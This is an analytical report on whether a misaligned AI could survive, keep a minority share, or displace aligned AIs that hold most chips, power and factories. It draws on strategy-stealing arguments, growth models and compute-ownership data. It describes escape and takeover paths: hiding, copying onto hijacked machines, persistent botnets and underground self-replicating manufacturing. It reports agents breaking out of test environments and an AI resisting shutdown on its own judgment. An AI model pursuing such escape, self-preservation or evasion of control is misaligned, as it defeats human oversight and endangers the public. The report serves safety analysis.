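# Whether a misaligned AI could persist where aligned AIs already control key infrastructure

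## What does it mean for a misaligned AI to persist?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what the people responsible for them intend. Much of the writing on it deals with the case where the first very capable system has the wrong aims and nobody is strong enough to stop it. In a different case, aligned AIs already run most of the world's computing, electricity and manufacturing when an AI with other aims appears. The aligned AIs might destroy it. It might also survive in some limited area, hold a small share of the world's resources permanently, or eventually take over.

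One intuition is that a large lead is decisive, because whoever owns nearly all the computers and factories can outspend and outbuild any latecomer. Another is that one dangerous system is enough to overcome that lead, because a defender has to succeed everywhere while an attacker needs to succeed only once. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives some support to the second intuition, arguing that a hostile AI can break the whole defence by winning in any one domain sufficient for takeover. However, it concludes that the overall balance between attack and defence remains uncertain.

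Nobody has observed a misaligned AI trying to persist where aligned AIs control key infrastructure, so whether one could is still a hypothesis. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four things that people tend to lump together: breaking into other people's systems, breaking out of test environments, full escape, and insider infiltration. AI agents have already done the first two. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI did both when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The other two remain hypothetical. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might hold the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), as IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports. His warning is about today's internet, which aligned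 AIs don't guard.

### Aligned and misaligned

An aligned AI reliably does what the people responsible for it intend, even when nobody is watching. A misaligned AI pursues aims that those people did not intend and would reject.

Misaligned behaviour is both unintended and competent, more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation. Incompetence alone doesn't count. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of an AI built to make money on the stock market. If it tries to make money but picks the wrong share, its behaviour is unintended, but its objective is fine. The question of persistence arises because a misaligned AI could competently try to stay in place, unlike nuclear contamination, which Carlsmith notes is also hard to clean up but doesn't try to remain.

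Alignment also comes in degrees. Carlsmith calls a system "fully aligned" if no physically possible input would bring out misaligned behaviour, and "practically aligned" if none of the inputs it will actually receive does so. The difference may never show in an AI that nothing is attacking, but it could matter a great deal for one that has to fight off a hostile newcomer, since the newcomer can search for inputs that bring out misaligned behaviour and supply them.

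An AI is always aligned with somebody. One that faithfully serves a dictator, for example, is aligned with the dictator. In this report, "incumbents" therefore means the aligned AIs together with the people and institutions they serve. The term doesn't imply that those people are good or that they agree with one another.

### Weights, copies and computing power

A current AI model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted until the model performs well. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file, some ordinary software and enough suitable chips can run many copies of the model. Shutting down a data centre stops the copies running there but does not affect a file stored elsewhere. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, thousands of disks may hold the file.

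Running a model takes far less computing than making a better one. By engineers' rule of thumb, a model with N weights does about 2N arithmetic operations to produce one token (a word or a piece of a word), a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Training it on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, because the model has to process each token and the training process also has to work out how to adjust every weight. Training therefore takes as much arithmetic as generating 3D tokens, so a model trained on ten trillion tokens would have to generate thirty trillion before running it had used as much computing as training it. The rule leaves out failed experiments and later rounds of training, which add to the computing needed to develop a better model.

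If persisting only means continuing to run, the requirements can be very low. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter's second-hand account of an Anthropic study, describes researchers spreading a model with 26 billion weights over 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens per second, about one word every three or four seconds. An AI in that condition is still running, but it has no prospect of training a successor on the same boxes.

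Carlsmith makes the same distinction in discussing computing power. More of it lets a misaligned AI run more copies, run them faster and train new systems. But if its original training took an enormous amount of computing power, improving on itself could take even more, although efficiency may also rise. So a system could have enough hardware to keep running but not enough to improve.

A misaligned AI would also need to keep access to its hardware, since it might easily rent a server and then lose it a week later. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests whether AI models can replicate themselves, and it scores separately how well a model obtains computing power, copies itself onto it and maintains access to it.

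### What the incumbents hold

Key infrastructure means data centres, chip factories, electricity, networks, automated industry and security forces. Each gives whoever controls it a different kind of power.

Data centres determine how many copies of an AI can work at once, whether on research, on watching for intruders or on running a business. They could become more important. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*, Anthropic has argued that once models can fully improve themselves, the pace of progress would depend almost entirely on the available computing power. If so, the AIs with more data centres would also become more capable than their rivals.

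A data centre holds a stock of computing power, but its chips wear out and newer ones outperform them. Whoever controls the chip factories decides who gets the next batch. The factories are slow to build and, by Carlsmith's account, cost billions of dollars each, so someone who captures a data centre without any access to new chips has an asset that loses value every year. Electricity limits how many chips anyone can run at once. Networks carry data, orders and payments between all these sites, and an AI would also use them to reach machines it doesn't own.

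Automated industry can build robots, power plants and more factories. Carlsmith points out that an AI would find an automated factory much easier to control than one that depends on human workers. More automation lets the aligned incumbents build more, but it also means a misaligned AI could do more with any factory it seized. Finally, security forces let the incumbents act on what they know. Finding a server in a warehouse is of limited use unless they have the authority and means to go in and switch it off.

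A misaligned AI could gain power without controlling infrastructure. Carlsmith's list of ways it might gain influence includes money, human labour and social influence, and a newcomer with no factory could still earn, steal, hire or persuade. But manufacturing and serious technical research, also on the list, tend to need large facilities, which people notice.

### Four ways it could end

Removal means that no copy of the misaligned AI is running and no recoverable copy of its weights remains. Hidden survival means that it keeps running but gains no noticeable share of resources. A lasting minority share means that it holds a small, stable part of total resources, either because it is strong enough to keep them or because the incumbents have agreed to let it do so. Displacement means that it grows until it overtakes the incumbents.

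Removal is a demanding standard, because a forgotten backup in a drawer is enough to fail it even when no copy of the AI is running. A dormant copy doesn't fit neatly into any of the four outcomes, since it does nothing until somebody starts it.

People often use an argument about one of these outcomes to draw conclusions about another. Suppose the incumbents have ten million AI chips, the newcomer has 200 stolen ones, and both double their holdings every year. After ten years, the incumbents have about ten billion chips and the newcomer has about 200,000. The ratio stays at 50,000 to one as long as the growth rates are equal, which is a good argument that the newcomer won't displace the incumbents. But the newcomer still exists, with about a thousand times the hardware it started with. Whether it survives depends on whether anyone finds its machines, which can't be inferred from the growth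 rates.

Conversely, an AI that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might be quite difficult to eradicate, as Carlsmith says, but it doesn't follow that the AI could go on to run the world.

One outcome can also turn into another. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a scenario in which an AI hides, sets up self-replicating manufacturing (underground if necessary), uses it to become more intelligent, and develops new weapons until it has one that will work. No measurements support this scenario, and several of its steps face the facilities problem above. But it does show that a forecast of hidden survival needs a date, because an AI that is hidden and harmless after one year may be neither after twenty.

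### One system or a succession of them

"Misaligned AI persists" can mean that a particular system lasts, or that some misaligned AI is nearly always around even though defenders remove every one. If a system trains successors to carry on its aims, it makes sense to count them as the same system, but a misaligned AI from a different developer's failed project would be a new one.

Misaligned AIs can be present most of the time even if no single one persists. Suppose they appear independently and at random, one every 30 days on average, and defenders take 60 days on average to remove each one. On average, two are then running at any given time. The share of the time in which at least one is running is 1 − e^(−L/A), where L is the average lifetime and A is the average gap between arrivals, which gives about 86 per cent. If defenders cut the average lifetime to three days, the share drops to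 about 10 per cent. Making new arrivals twenty times rarer would have the same effect, but that depends mainly on controlling who builds and releases AI rather than on finding and removing it.

There are reasons to expect new misaligned AIs to keep appearing. Once some developers can build highly capable AI, Carlsmith expects more and more others to become able to do so unless someone actively prevents it, and they will differ in how careful they are. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* adds that, as such systems multiply, somebody may eventually misuse one deliberately by telling it to hide, improve itself and take over.

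### The premises, and how each can fail in part

The question assumes that the incumbent AIs are aligned, that the misaligned AI comes later, and that the incumbents hold most of the resources. Each assumption can be partly true.

Present systems don't clearly satisfy the assumption of alignment, given the incidents at OpenAI recounted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Future ones might satisfy it for a time, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a successfully aligned AI may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems. The misaligned AI could also be one of the incumbents' own models after a bad update, already in their data centres.

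How much a late start matters depends on what the early starter does with the time. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this in a draft on whether one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) or several will shape the future. The first power-seeking AI prepares an attack and the next one prepares a defence. The first ends up alone if

AT < LT + DT

where AT is the time the attack takes to prepare, DT the time the defence takes, and LT the lag between the two systems. All three are uncertain, so the authors treat them as normally distributed. With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, the first AI almost certainly ends up alone. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the probability falls to about 0.3 per cent.

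The inequality shows why arriving late is a disadvantage, but it needs changes before it applies to aligned incumbents. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's first mover attacks as soon as it can, whereas incumbents who answer to people might hesitate. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* stresses that defensive AI has to respect laws that a hostile AI can ignore. The model also doesn't account for hidden survival. In it, an attack permanently disempowers any rival that has no defence ready, but real incumbents would have to find the rival first, and a disempowered AI may still be running somewhere.

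Saying that the incumbents hold "most" resources could mean 60 per cent or 99.9, and it could be true of chip factories but not of networks. The incumbents may also own infrastructure they don't control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times, says that in the July incident OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure to its agents. A majority could also become less of an advantage. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. A dangerous newcomer could then need fewer and fewer chips, even if the incumbents kept their share of the world's supply.

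## Do those who start with most of the resources keep them?

Suppose the incumbents hold 99 per cent of the world's resources and a misaligned AI holds the other 1 per cent. According to an argument from game theory, the incumbents can expect to keep their 99 per cent as long as they can do whatever the misaligned AI does. Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* provides the mathematics, and Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies it to competition between humans and unaligned AI.

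### Ninety-nine groups against one

Taylor models the competition as a unit-sum game. Each player chooses an action, and the game divides one unit of resources among the players, with nobody getting less than zero. The division may also depend on a fact about the world that no player knows. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap payoffs.

Suppose one of 100 players is the misaligned AI and the other 99 belong to the incumbents. If each of the 99 chooses its actions the same way the misaligned AI does, all 100 are in the same position, so each can expect a hundredth of the total and the incumbents together can expect 99 hundredths. The incumbents don't need to know which strategy is best, because if the misaligned AI has found a very good one, their 99 players are using it too.

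Taylor shows that, in general, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is any whole number above 1, can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k. It does so by splitting into groups the size of its opponent. For a coalition with 99 per cent of the players, k is 100, so it can secure an expected share of at least 99 per cent. If the sizes don't divide evenly, some players are left over and may lose out, so a coalition with 60 per cent of the players can be sure of an expected share of only half.

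A comment under Taylor's post points out that no better guarantee is possible, and a game with five players shows why. Everyone picks red or blue, each member of the larger group pays a dollar, and the smaller group splits the money. Two allies always pick one of each colour. If the other three pick two blues and a red, the three blue players pay a dollar each and the two red players get $1.50 each, so the allies together gain 50 cents from the majority. If the three all pick the same colour, they lose three dollars. A coalition loses much less against a small opponent. With 98.5 per cent, it can still secure about 98.48.

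The guarantee protects the incumbents' share but doesn't remove the misaligned AI. When all 100 players follow the same strategy, the misaligned AI keeps its hundredth of the resources for as long as the game lasts. So the argument is a reason to doubt that the misaligned AI would displace the incumbents, but the AI could still keep a minority share indefinitely.

It doesn't guarantee the misaligned AI that share either. Taylor also describes games in which a majority can take nearly everything. Suppose players are rewarded only if they choose the most popular of 1,000 actions. A majority can secretly agree on a random action, leaving an outsider a one in 1,000 chance of guessing it. Incumbents who traded only with holders of a secret key would be doing something similar. Christiano makes the more general point that a large coalition doesn't have to rely on copying, because it can stop a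 minority from doing something bad.

### What a majority can copy

Taylor's players are interchangeable, but a misaligned AI and a group of people with aligned AIs are not, so Christiano needs an extra premise, the strategy-stealing assumption. This is the assumption that for any plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the distant future, an equally large group of humans has a similar plan that would gain them about as much flexible influence. The name comes from game theory and doesn't imply spying.

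Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for. Money, chips and electricity are flexible, while a warehouse full of paperclips isn't. People need flexible influence because they don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas a misaligned AI may already know. This difference doesn't have to slow people down while they are still gathering resources. If the misaligned AI's plan starts with making money, an aligned AI can follow the same plan and keep the money for people.

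A majority can copy a minority's strategies, but the reverse is often not possible. For example, the value of working mainly with partners who have the same aims depends on how many such partners exist. A majority therefore loses nothing by copying this strategy from a minority, while a minority with unusual aims would gain little from it.

Taylor's proof requires the incumbents to know the newcomer's strategy, which a newcomer in hiding won't reveal. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares this to a hedge fund whose rival keeps its methods secret, and adds that a fund may know the method but lack the engineers to use it. Christiano's version depends less on observing the newcomer, because he imagines the aligned AI finding strategies by the same procedure the unaligned AI used. Incumbents with most of the world's computing power should be good at that if their AIs are about as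 capable as the newcomer.

Theft is harder for the incumbents to copy usefully. If the newcomer grows by hijacking the incumbents' computers, copying this literally would mean that the incumbents' 99 groups hijack one another's, which would waste a great deal of effort and leave them no richer overall. They would do better to secure their computers. Taylor acknowledges part of this problem. She notes that the best way to gain resources depends on a player's circumstances, and leaves open how to adapt one player's strategy to another's situation.

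### When growth rates differ

Suppose the assumption fails and one side grows faster. Let M be what the misaligned AI holds and A what the incumbents hold. If M grows at a constant rate m and A at a constant rate a, the odds M/A change over t years as

M/A after t years = (M/A at the start) × e^(dt), where d = m − a

If d is zero, the odds never change, as with the 200 stolen chips that doubled every year alongside the incumbents' ten million. If d is positive, the misaligned AI eventually overtakes the incumbents, however small it was at the start. If it starts with a 1 per cent share, its odds are 1 to 99 and must rise by a factor of 99 for the two sides to be equal. This takes ln(99)/d years, or about 4.6/d.

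| Growth advantage d, per year | From a 1 per cent share to half | From 200 chips against ten million to equality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 460 years | 1,080 years |
| 0.05 | 92 years | 216 years |
| 0.5 | 9 years | 22 years |

The time a newcomer takes to catch up depends only weakly on its starting odds. The newcomer with 200 chips starts with odds about 500 times worse than the one with a 1 per cent share, but takes only 2.4 times as long to catch up. Halving d doubles the time. If the incumbents can't remove a misaligned AI, they should worry more about how fast it grows than about how much it already has.

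Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* puts growth in income per head in the most advanced economies at about 2 per cent a year since 1900, and calls growth in world output "explosive" above 30 per cent. With d at 0.5, the newcomer would have to grow by about 65 per cent a year even if the incumbents didn't grow at all. Small organisations sometimes grow that fast by buying or renting things that already exist. But to keep growing that fast until it owned half of everything, the newcomer would have to build on an enormous scale, and the incumbents would almost certainly notice. So the formula shows what a lasting advantage would do, but not whether anyone could sustain one.

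If d is negative, the misaligned AI's share shrinks. At −0.05, it falls from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent in 92 years. But its holdings can still grow during that time. If the incumbents grow at a rate of 0.10 and the misaligned AI at 0.05, its holdings grow 99-fold over the 92 years. To eliminate it, the incumbents would have to make its growth rate, m, negative by shutting down its machines faster than it acquires new ones.

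Being small could itself make d negative. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which is about countries rather than AIs, considers economies whose growth keeps accelerating because they can turn output into more AI labour. In its simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. An economy with 99 per cent of the total would at first grow 99 times as fast as one with 1 per cent, and by the time the larger economy had doubled, the smaller one would have grown by half a per cent.

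That model leaves out trade and copying. A newcomer that can trade with the incumbents shares in their growth, and it can also copy their strategies and the technology they spent heavily to develop. Forethought finds copying technology the most convincing objection to its own argument, and points out that Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting existing technology.

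### Where a growth advantage could come from

The alignment tax is the loss of speed or capability, or the added cost, that comes from keeping an AI aligned. Researchers usually measure the loss of capability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards.

A drop in test scores isn't yet a growth handicap. If the aligned AIs lose a tenth of their resources once and then grow as fast as before, a rival with 1 per cent rises to about 1.1 per cent and stays there. The loss compounds only if it slows down everything the incumbents do to expand. If their growth rate would be g without the tax and the tax removes a fraction τ of it, a rival that pays no tax has an advantage of

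d = τg

With a tax of 10 per cent and a growth rate of 0.02, a misaligned AI would take about 2,300 years to go from 1 per cent to half of all resources. At a growth rate of 0.3 it would take about 150 years, and at a rate of 3, about 15. In each case, the incumbents would first double their holdings about 60 times, to roughly a billion billion times their original size. Growth may well run out before then. Forethought notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Going from all the sunlight that falls on the Earth to the sun's entire output would therefore allow only about 30 doublings.

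Slow human approval could be much more serious, because it may take the same time however fast everything else becomes. Suppose the incumbents' economy could double every year, but waiting for people to approve decisions adds a month to each doubling. Then d is about 0.05, and the misaligned AI takes 86 years to get from 1 per cent to half. If the economy could double every month, a month's wait would halve its growth rate, and the misaligned AI would need only about 13 months. This assumes that the misaligned AI can grow as fast as the incumbents could without the wait, which is doubtful if it runs on a few hijacked servers. Still, the example suggests that human oversight that slows the incumbents only slightly today could hold them back much more in a fast-growing economy.

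People also want to use some of their resources now. In Christiano's example, an AI with 1 per cent of the world's resources devotes all of them to influencing the future, while people devote only a tenth of their 99 per cent. The AI then competes against 9.9 per cent and could end up with about a tenth of the influence.

Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, and suggests that a majority might recover the loss by taxing savers. The advantage is indeed one-time if people put aside a fixed sum and reinvest everything it earns. But if they consume part of their returns every year, the gap keeps growing. If returns are 10 per cent a year and people consume half of them, d is 0.05 and the 92-year figure applies again.

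Nobody has measured the alignment tax on AIs that run an economy. Evidence from current models doesn't show that it has to be large. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on evaluation and safety, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a trade-off between them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic data to a model's early training improved its alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

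The tax could even be negative if work on alignment also makes AI more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues for this, and reports that about 65 per cent of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers rejected the idea that alignment and capability are mutually exclusive goals. The survey only measures opinion, but if those researchers are right, alignment could give the incumbents a growth advantage.

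Even with a perfect training method, an aligned AI could be at a disadvantage because of its aims. Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), distinguishes this disadvantage from the difficulty of giving an AI the intended aims. An AI that won't lie or steal may be at a disadvantage against one that will, however easy it was to train. His extreme case is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume. It might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Anyone who wanted those resources for something else couldn't copy that strategy without defeating their own purpose, and they couldn't bargain the locust out of it, because burning resources is what it wants. Carlsmith concludes that good futures probably require limits on such competition, and he worries about how much control over everyone those limits would take.

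### Christiano's eleven failures

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He considers failure to align AI by far the most important. If people can build very capable AIs but can't choose the AIs' aims, building one is useful only to someone who happens to share its aims. Assuming that the incumbent AIs are aligned removes this problem, but only to the extent that their alignment is complete.

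Three other items on the list could give some aims a growth advantage. First, institutions can develop agendas of their own, and those that pursue short-term metrics may be easier to build. Christiano thinks institutions are currently too weak for this to matter much, since a company passes most of its gains on to its staff and shareholders. Second, agents with simple, explicit aims may find it easier to merge into an efficient coalition, because they can write down a compromise between those aims. People who haven't yet decided what they want can't do that, but he thinks they could divide the proceeds equally, vote on how to use them, or hold a lottery. Third, people care about things besides long-run influence. They want to spend now, and they have scruples about how they acquire resources. An unscrupulous AI could exploit those scruples unless the majority agreed to crush it.

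Another three failures need no difference in growth, because they change what the majority wants:

- Values drift from one generation to the next. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no reliable way to make his descendants share them. Christiano calls this the most important failure historically, but he is fairly willing to trust future generations, and he expects machines to be making most decisions within 60 years.
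- An aligned AI that does whatever Paul wants can be turned by changing what Paul wants. Paul could protect himself by talking to people only under strict controls, but he might not accept such a life.
- Some aims may be easier to argue for than others. If "maximise the complexity of the universe" persuades people more easily than a subtler ideal does, its supporters can recruit in a way that others can't match.

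These would appear in the growth formula as sudden transfers from A to M. A misaligned AI that persuaded the owners of a tenth of the incumbents' resources to back it would go from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent without building anything. Growing to that share at d = 0.05 would take about 50 years.

Christiano also lists human fragility, since a misaligned AI could release a plague that harms people but not itself, although he adds that machines depend on complicated infrastructure too. Another item is value-sensitive bargaining, in which a minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half, a threat the majority can't copy. A reckless agent could also use productive technologies that carry a risk of extinction. Christiano thinks this last problem is small, because extinction seems more likely to come from somebody trying to kill everyone than from an accident. Finally, he suggests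 that our civilisation might be a simulation, which could change the best strategy in strange ways but doesn't obviously favour either side.

He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough that people can basically act as if it were. In a poll attached to the post, 23 readers gave that conclusion probabilities ranging from 5 to 75 per cent, with a median of 28. The sample is small and self-selected, but it shows that the assumption isn't settled. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on the post that humans who had solved alignment, held 99 per cent of resources and weren't fighting among themselves would probably keep at least that share. He was less sure how the world would get into that position.

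### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai objects, in the discussion under Christiano's post, that an AI may be unable to both defer to its users and compete at full strength. People make mistakes about what will serve them in the long run. An AI that defers to those mistakes will plan less well than one that pursues its own aims with superhuman skill, and misaligned rivals will exploit the mistakes. For example, people who fail to understand a complicated strategy may be unable to approve its use.

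Christiano replied that Dai was reading "the user's short-term preferences" too narrowly. He meant something closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to "start a car company". The AI can judge which resources are worth having, so the user doesn't have to. It can use everything an unaligned AI would know, and act on what the user would want after thinking it over properly.

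Dai answered with an analogy to chess. A person playing against a superhuman AI may know that the opponent is getting the better position and still not know how to respond. The only remedy is to hand every move to an AI that plays purely to win. Similarly, he argued, people might know that a misaligned AI was collecting more useful resources but be unable to match it while keeping real control of their own AI. Christiano thought that if the user and the AI both understood this, the AI should do at least as well as it would by using the rival's strategy.

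Dai and Christiano didn't settle what happens when an AI is trying to do what a person would want on reflection, but that person orders something else. Suppose someone presses the off switch, and the AI believes that on reflection they would want it to keep running. Dai pointed out that an AI acting on that belief would resist, so it wouldn't be correctable in the ordinary sense. Christiano answered that, for robustness, people might want to make AIs always accept correction, even when those people wouldn't prefer it on reflection. Such an AI would sometimes have to abandon a plan that was right, a disadvantage that a misaligned rival doesn't have. Neither estimated how large that disadvantage would be.

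## What can the owners of chips, power and factories deny a newcomer?

Aligning one powerful AI doesn't stop somebody else from building an unaligned one. Otto Barten, in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023), considers three ways to deal with this. One is a pivotal act, in which the first aligned AI permanently prevents anyone from building a dangerous one. The usual example, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is melting all the world's GPUs, the processors that run most AI. Another is lasting regulation that keeps advanced AI out of unsafe hands. The third is a balance that favours defence, so that aligned AIs can protect people from unaligned ones indefinitely. Barten expected attack to beat defence, so he favoured regulation.

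Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the economics of advanced AI, argued that aligned AI could hold off a latecomer. If people can trust AI to do research and to run industry and security forces, it can push technology to its limits and build an enormous industrial base, partly from unclaimed resources in space. A later AI could not then close the gap in resources, even if its technology caught up. Shulman also thought that rich defenders could withstand biological, cyber and nuclear attacks. In his view, the case for a permanent ban depends almost entirely on expecting alignment to fail.

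Barten answered that an aligned AI has to do what people want, and people may not want it to expand that far. He expected most people to find an industrial base in space frightening even if experts vouched for it, and thought any remotely democratic process would take a long time to approve one. He also doubted that every AI able to take over the world could build such a base. Shulman responded that holding back could look just as frightening. Growth that fast might let one country disarm its rivals, so governments would have to make verifiable agreements or expand quickly themselves.

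The resource gap therefore depends partly on a political choice. Forethought similarly finds that the country leading in AI could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it tried hard to.

Incumbents that own a resource can sometimes keep a newcomer from getting it at any price, but more often they can only outspend the newcomer, so that it gets less.

### Who owns the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. It converts different chips into "H100-equivalents", each equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google alone at about five million units, roughly 25 per cent of the total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. Chinese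 companies together owned just over 5 per cent. Everyone else owned nearly a quarter, or almost five million units.

Companies that own AI chips often rent them to others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million units at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that both rented nearly all of them from cloud companies. Together with Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI, they used about 6.1 million units, less than a third of the world's stock. So if incumbents controlled the leading AI developers but not the companies that rent out chips, most of the world's AI computing would be outside their control.

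Because chips can be rented, their owners can currently outspend a newcomer but mostly can't exclude it. A cloud company can refuse a customer only if it knows whom to refuse, and that customer can then try another company. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) recommends that governments stop malicious actors from getting access to large computing clusters. Such a rule would seriously hinder a newcomer that wanted to train a leading model, but would do much less to stop one that needed only a few rented chips.

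Export controls on China show how well a powerful government can keep others from getting chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers and other sellers moved more than 100,000 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips into China in 2024, although the number is very uncertain. Later reports suggest that at least tens of thousands more arrived in 2025. Epoch leaves these chips out of its ownership figures, but thinks smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions needed to significantly narrow the gap with the American companies.

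A hundred thousand chips is at most half a per cent of the world's stock, but it is about as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2023, which Epoch estimates at 103,000 units. The controls kept China's share small, but if one buyer had got all the chips that leaked through, they could have equipped a leading AI developer of two years earlier. A misaligned AI would probably find smuggling harder than a network of companies does, because it would need people to receive, house and connect the chips.

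### Where new chips come from

Existing owners can stop a newcomer from making advanced chips much more easily than they can stop it from using them. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel manufacture the most advanced processors in volume, and TSMC makes most of those used for AI. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. To do without these companies, a newcomer would have to reproduce decades of specialised engineering, and the equipment is too large and delicate to run in secret.

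Even so, a country can respond by making its own, less capable chips. Epoch reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, after tighter American controls interrupted Nvidia's sales. But China had a large electronics industry and a government willing to pay, both of which a misaligned AI without factories would lack.

Today the chip market is still fairly open. Nvidia's four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, and smaller buyers account for the rest. That could change, because Epoch AI expects that within a few years the leading developers may be using a much larger share of the world's computing power, and that their growth would then depend on how fast factories can make chips. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching a trillion dollars a year.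 One company's purchase doesn't prevent another's while factories can expand to meet demand, but once they can't, incumbents can exclude other buyers by outspending them.

Cutting off new chips can also weaken a newcomer that already has some. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. A rival that had matched it at the start and then bought no more chips would have ended with about 6 per cent as much, even if all its chips still worked.

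### Electricity, money, data and robots

According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Each H100-equivalent therefore uses a little less electricity than one home. A newcomer with 200 of them would need about as much power as a large village, and one with 100,000 would need as much as the homes of a city. Whoever runs the grid can refuse to connect the larger site but can't easily deny power to the smaller one, which could run on solar panels or generators or spread its machines over many buildings. Electricity therefore limits how far a newcomer can grow more than whether it can run at all.

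Money mainly lets the incumbents outspend a newcomer. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, and a newcomer with a few million dollars can't match that, though it can still rent some chips. Banks can freeze a newcomer's accounts if they can identify the owner. More importantly, if the incumbents refused to sell the best chips and models, a misaligned AI that grew rich would have less to spend its money on.

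Data is harder to withhold, because copying it costs almost nothing and the original owner keeps it. Nobody can now exclude a newcomer from text that has been public for years, but incumbents can keep private what they learn from their factories, laboratories and billions of conversations with users. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that an actor with most of the high-quality data could gain a considerable advantage, but also that better algorithms reduce the amount of data a model needs. Incumbents who sell access to their models give away some of this advantage, because a rival can sometimes recover part of what a model has learned by training another model on its answers (distillation).

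Owners can lock up, disable or take back their robots. Robots that can help build more robots matter most, because whoever has them can turn energy and raw materials into a larger workforce. A newcomer without any would have to buy, steal or build its first set. To prevent that, incumbents would have to control sales of general-purpose robots as well as the factories, and the newcomer might still hire people to do the work.

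### Economies of scale

Big organisations can spread fixed costs, such as designing a chip, over more output than small ones. That should let them undersell their rivals and keep growing. Among humans, coordination hinders this growth because the work it takes rises faster than the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. If every pair had to settle its differences, each person in the larger group would spend about a hundred times as long on it. Hierarchies avoid much of this work, but they create managers with interests of their own.

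Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do) would remove much of this limit. AIs with the same aims have less need for the contracts, incentives and supervision that stop people from working against one another. He concluded that a country could gain an advantage over others by putting its economy under AIs that all serve one leader or a small, closely coordinated group.

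The incumbents' advantage is largest if they act as a single organisation. They give up part of it if they keep separate companies, courts and governments that check one another. A misaligned AI's copies might coordinate just as easily, but far fewer of them would share the fixed costs.

Economies of scale don't exclude anyone. A company with low prices can ruin a competitor, but the competitor can also buy from it at those prices, so a newcomer could buy chips whose design millions of other customers have already paid for. It would lose that benefit only if the incumbents refused to trade with it. If the newcomer isn't trying to sell anything, it doesn't matter that it can't match their prices.

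### How a lead in computing wears away

Economists and strategists disagree about whether a lead in AI would last. RAND, an American research organisation, describes one view in which rivals invest and imitate until early advantages disappear, and another in which AGI lets the leader entrench its position permanently. Pilz and colleagues model how capabilities can spread while the leader stays ahead.

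In their model, a developer spends i dollars and gets b computing operations, where

b = f_h(i)

The function f_h stands for hardware price performance, or how many operations a dollar buys. Those operations train a model with performance p, where

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_a is the efficiency of the algorithms. As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. The performance available for a given budget also rises, so the biggest spender moves ahead as well. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, and the largest developers had moved on to other work.

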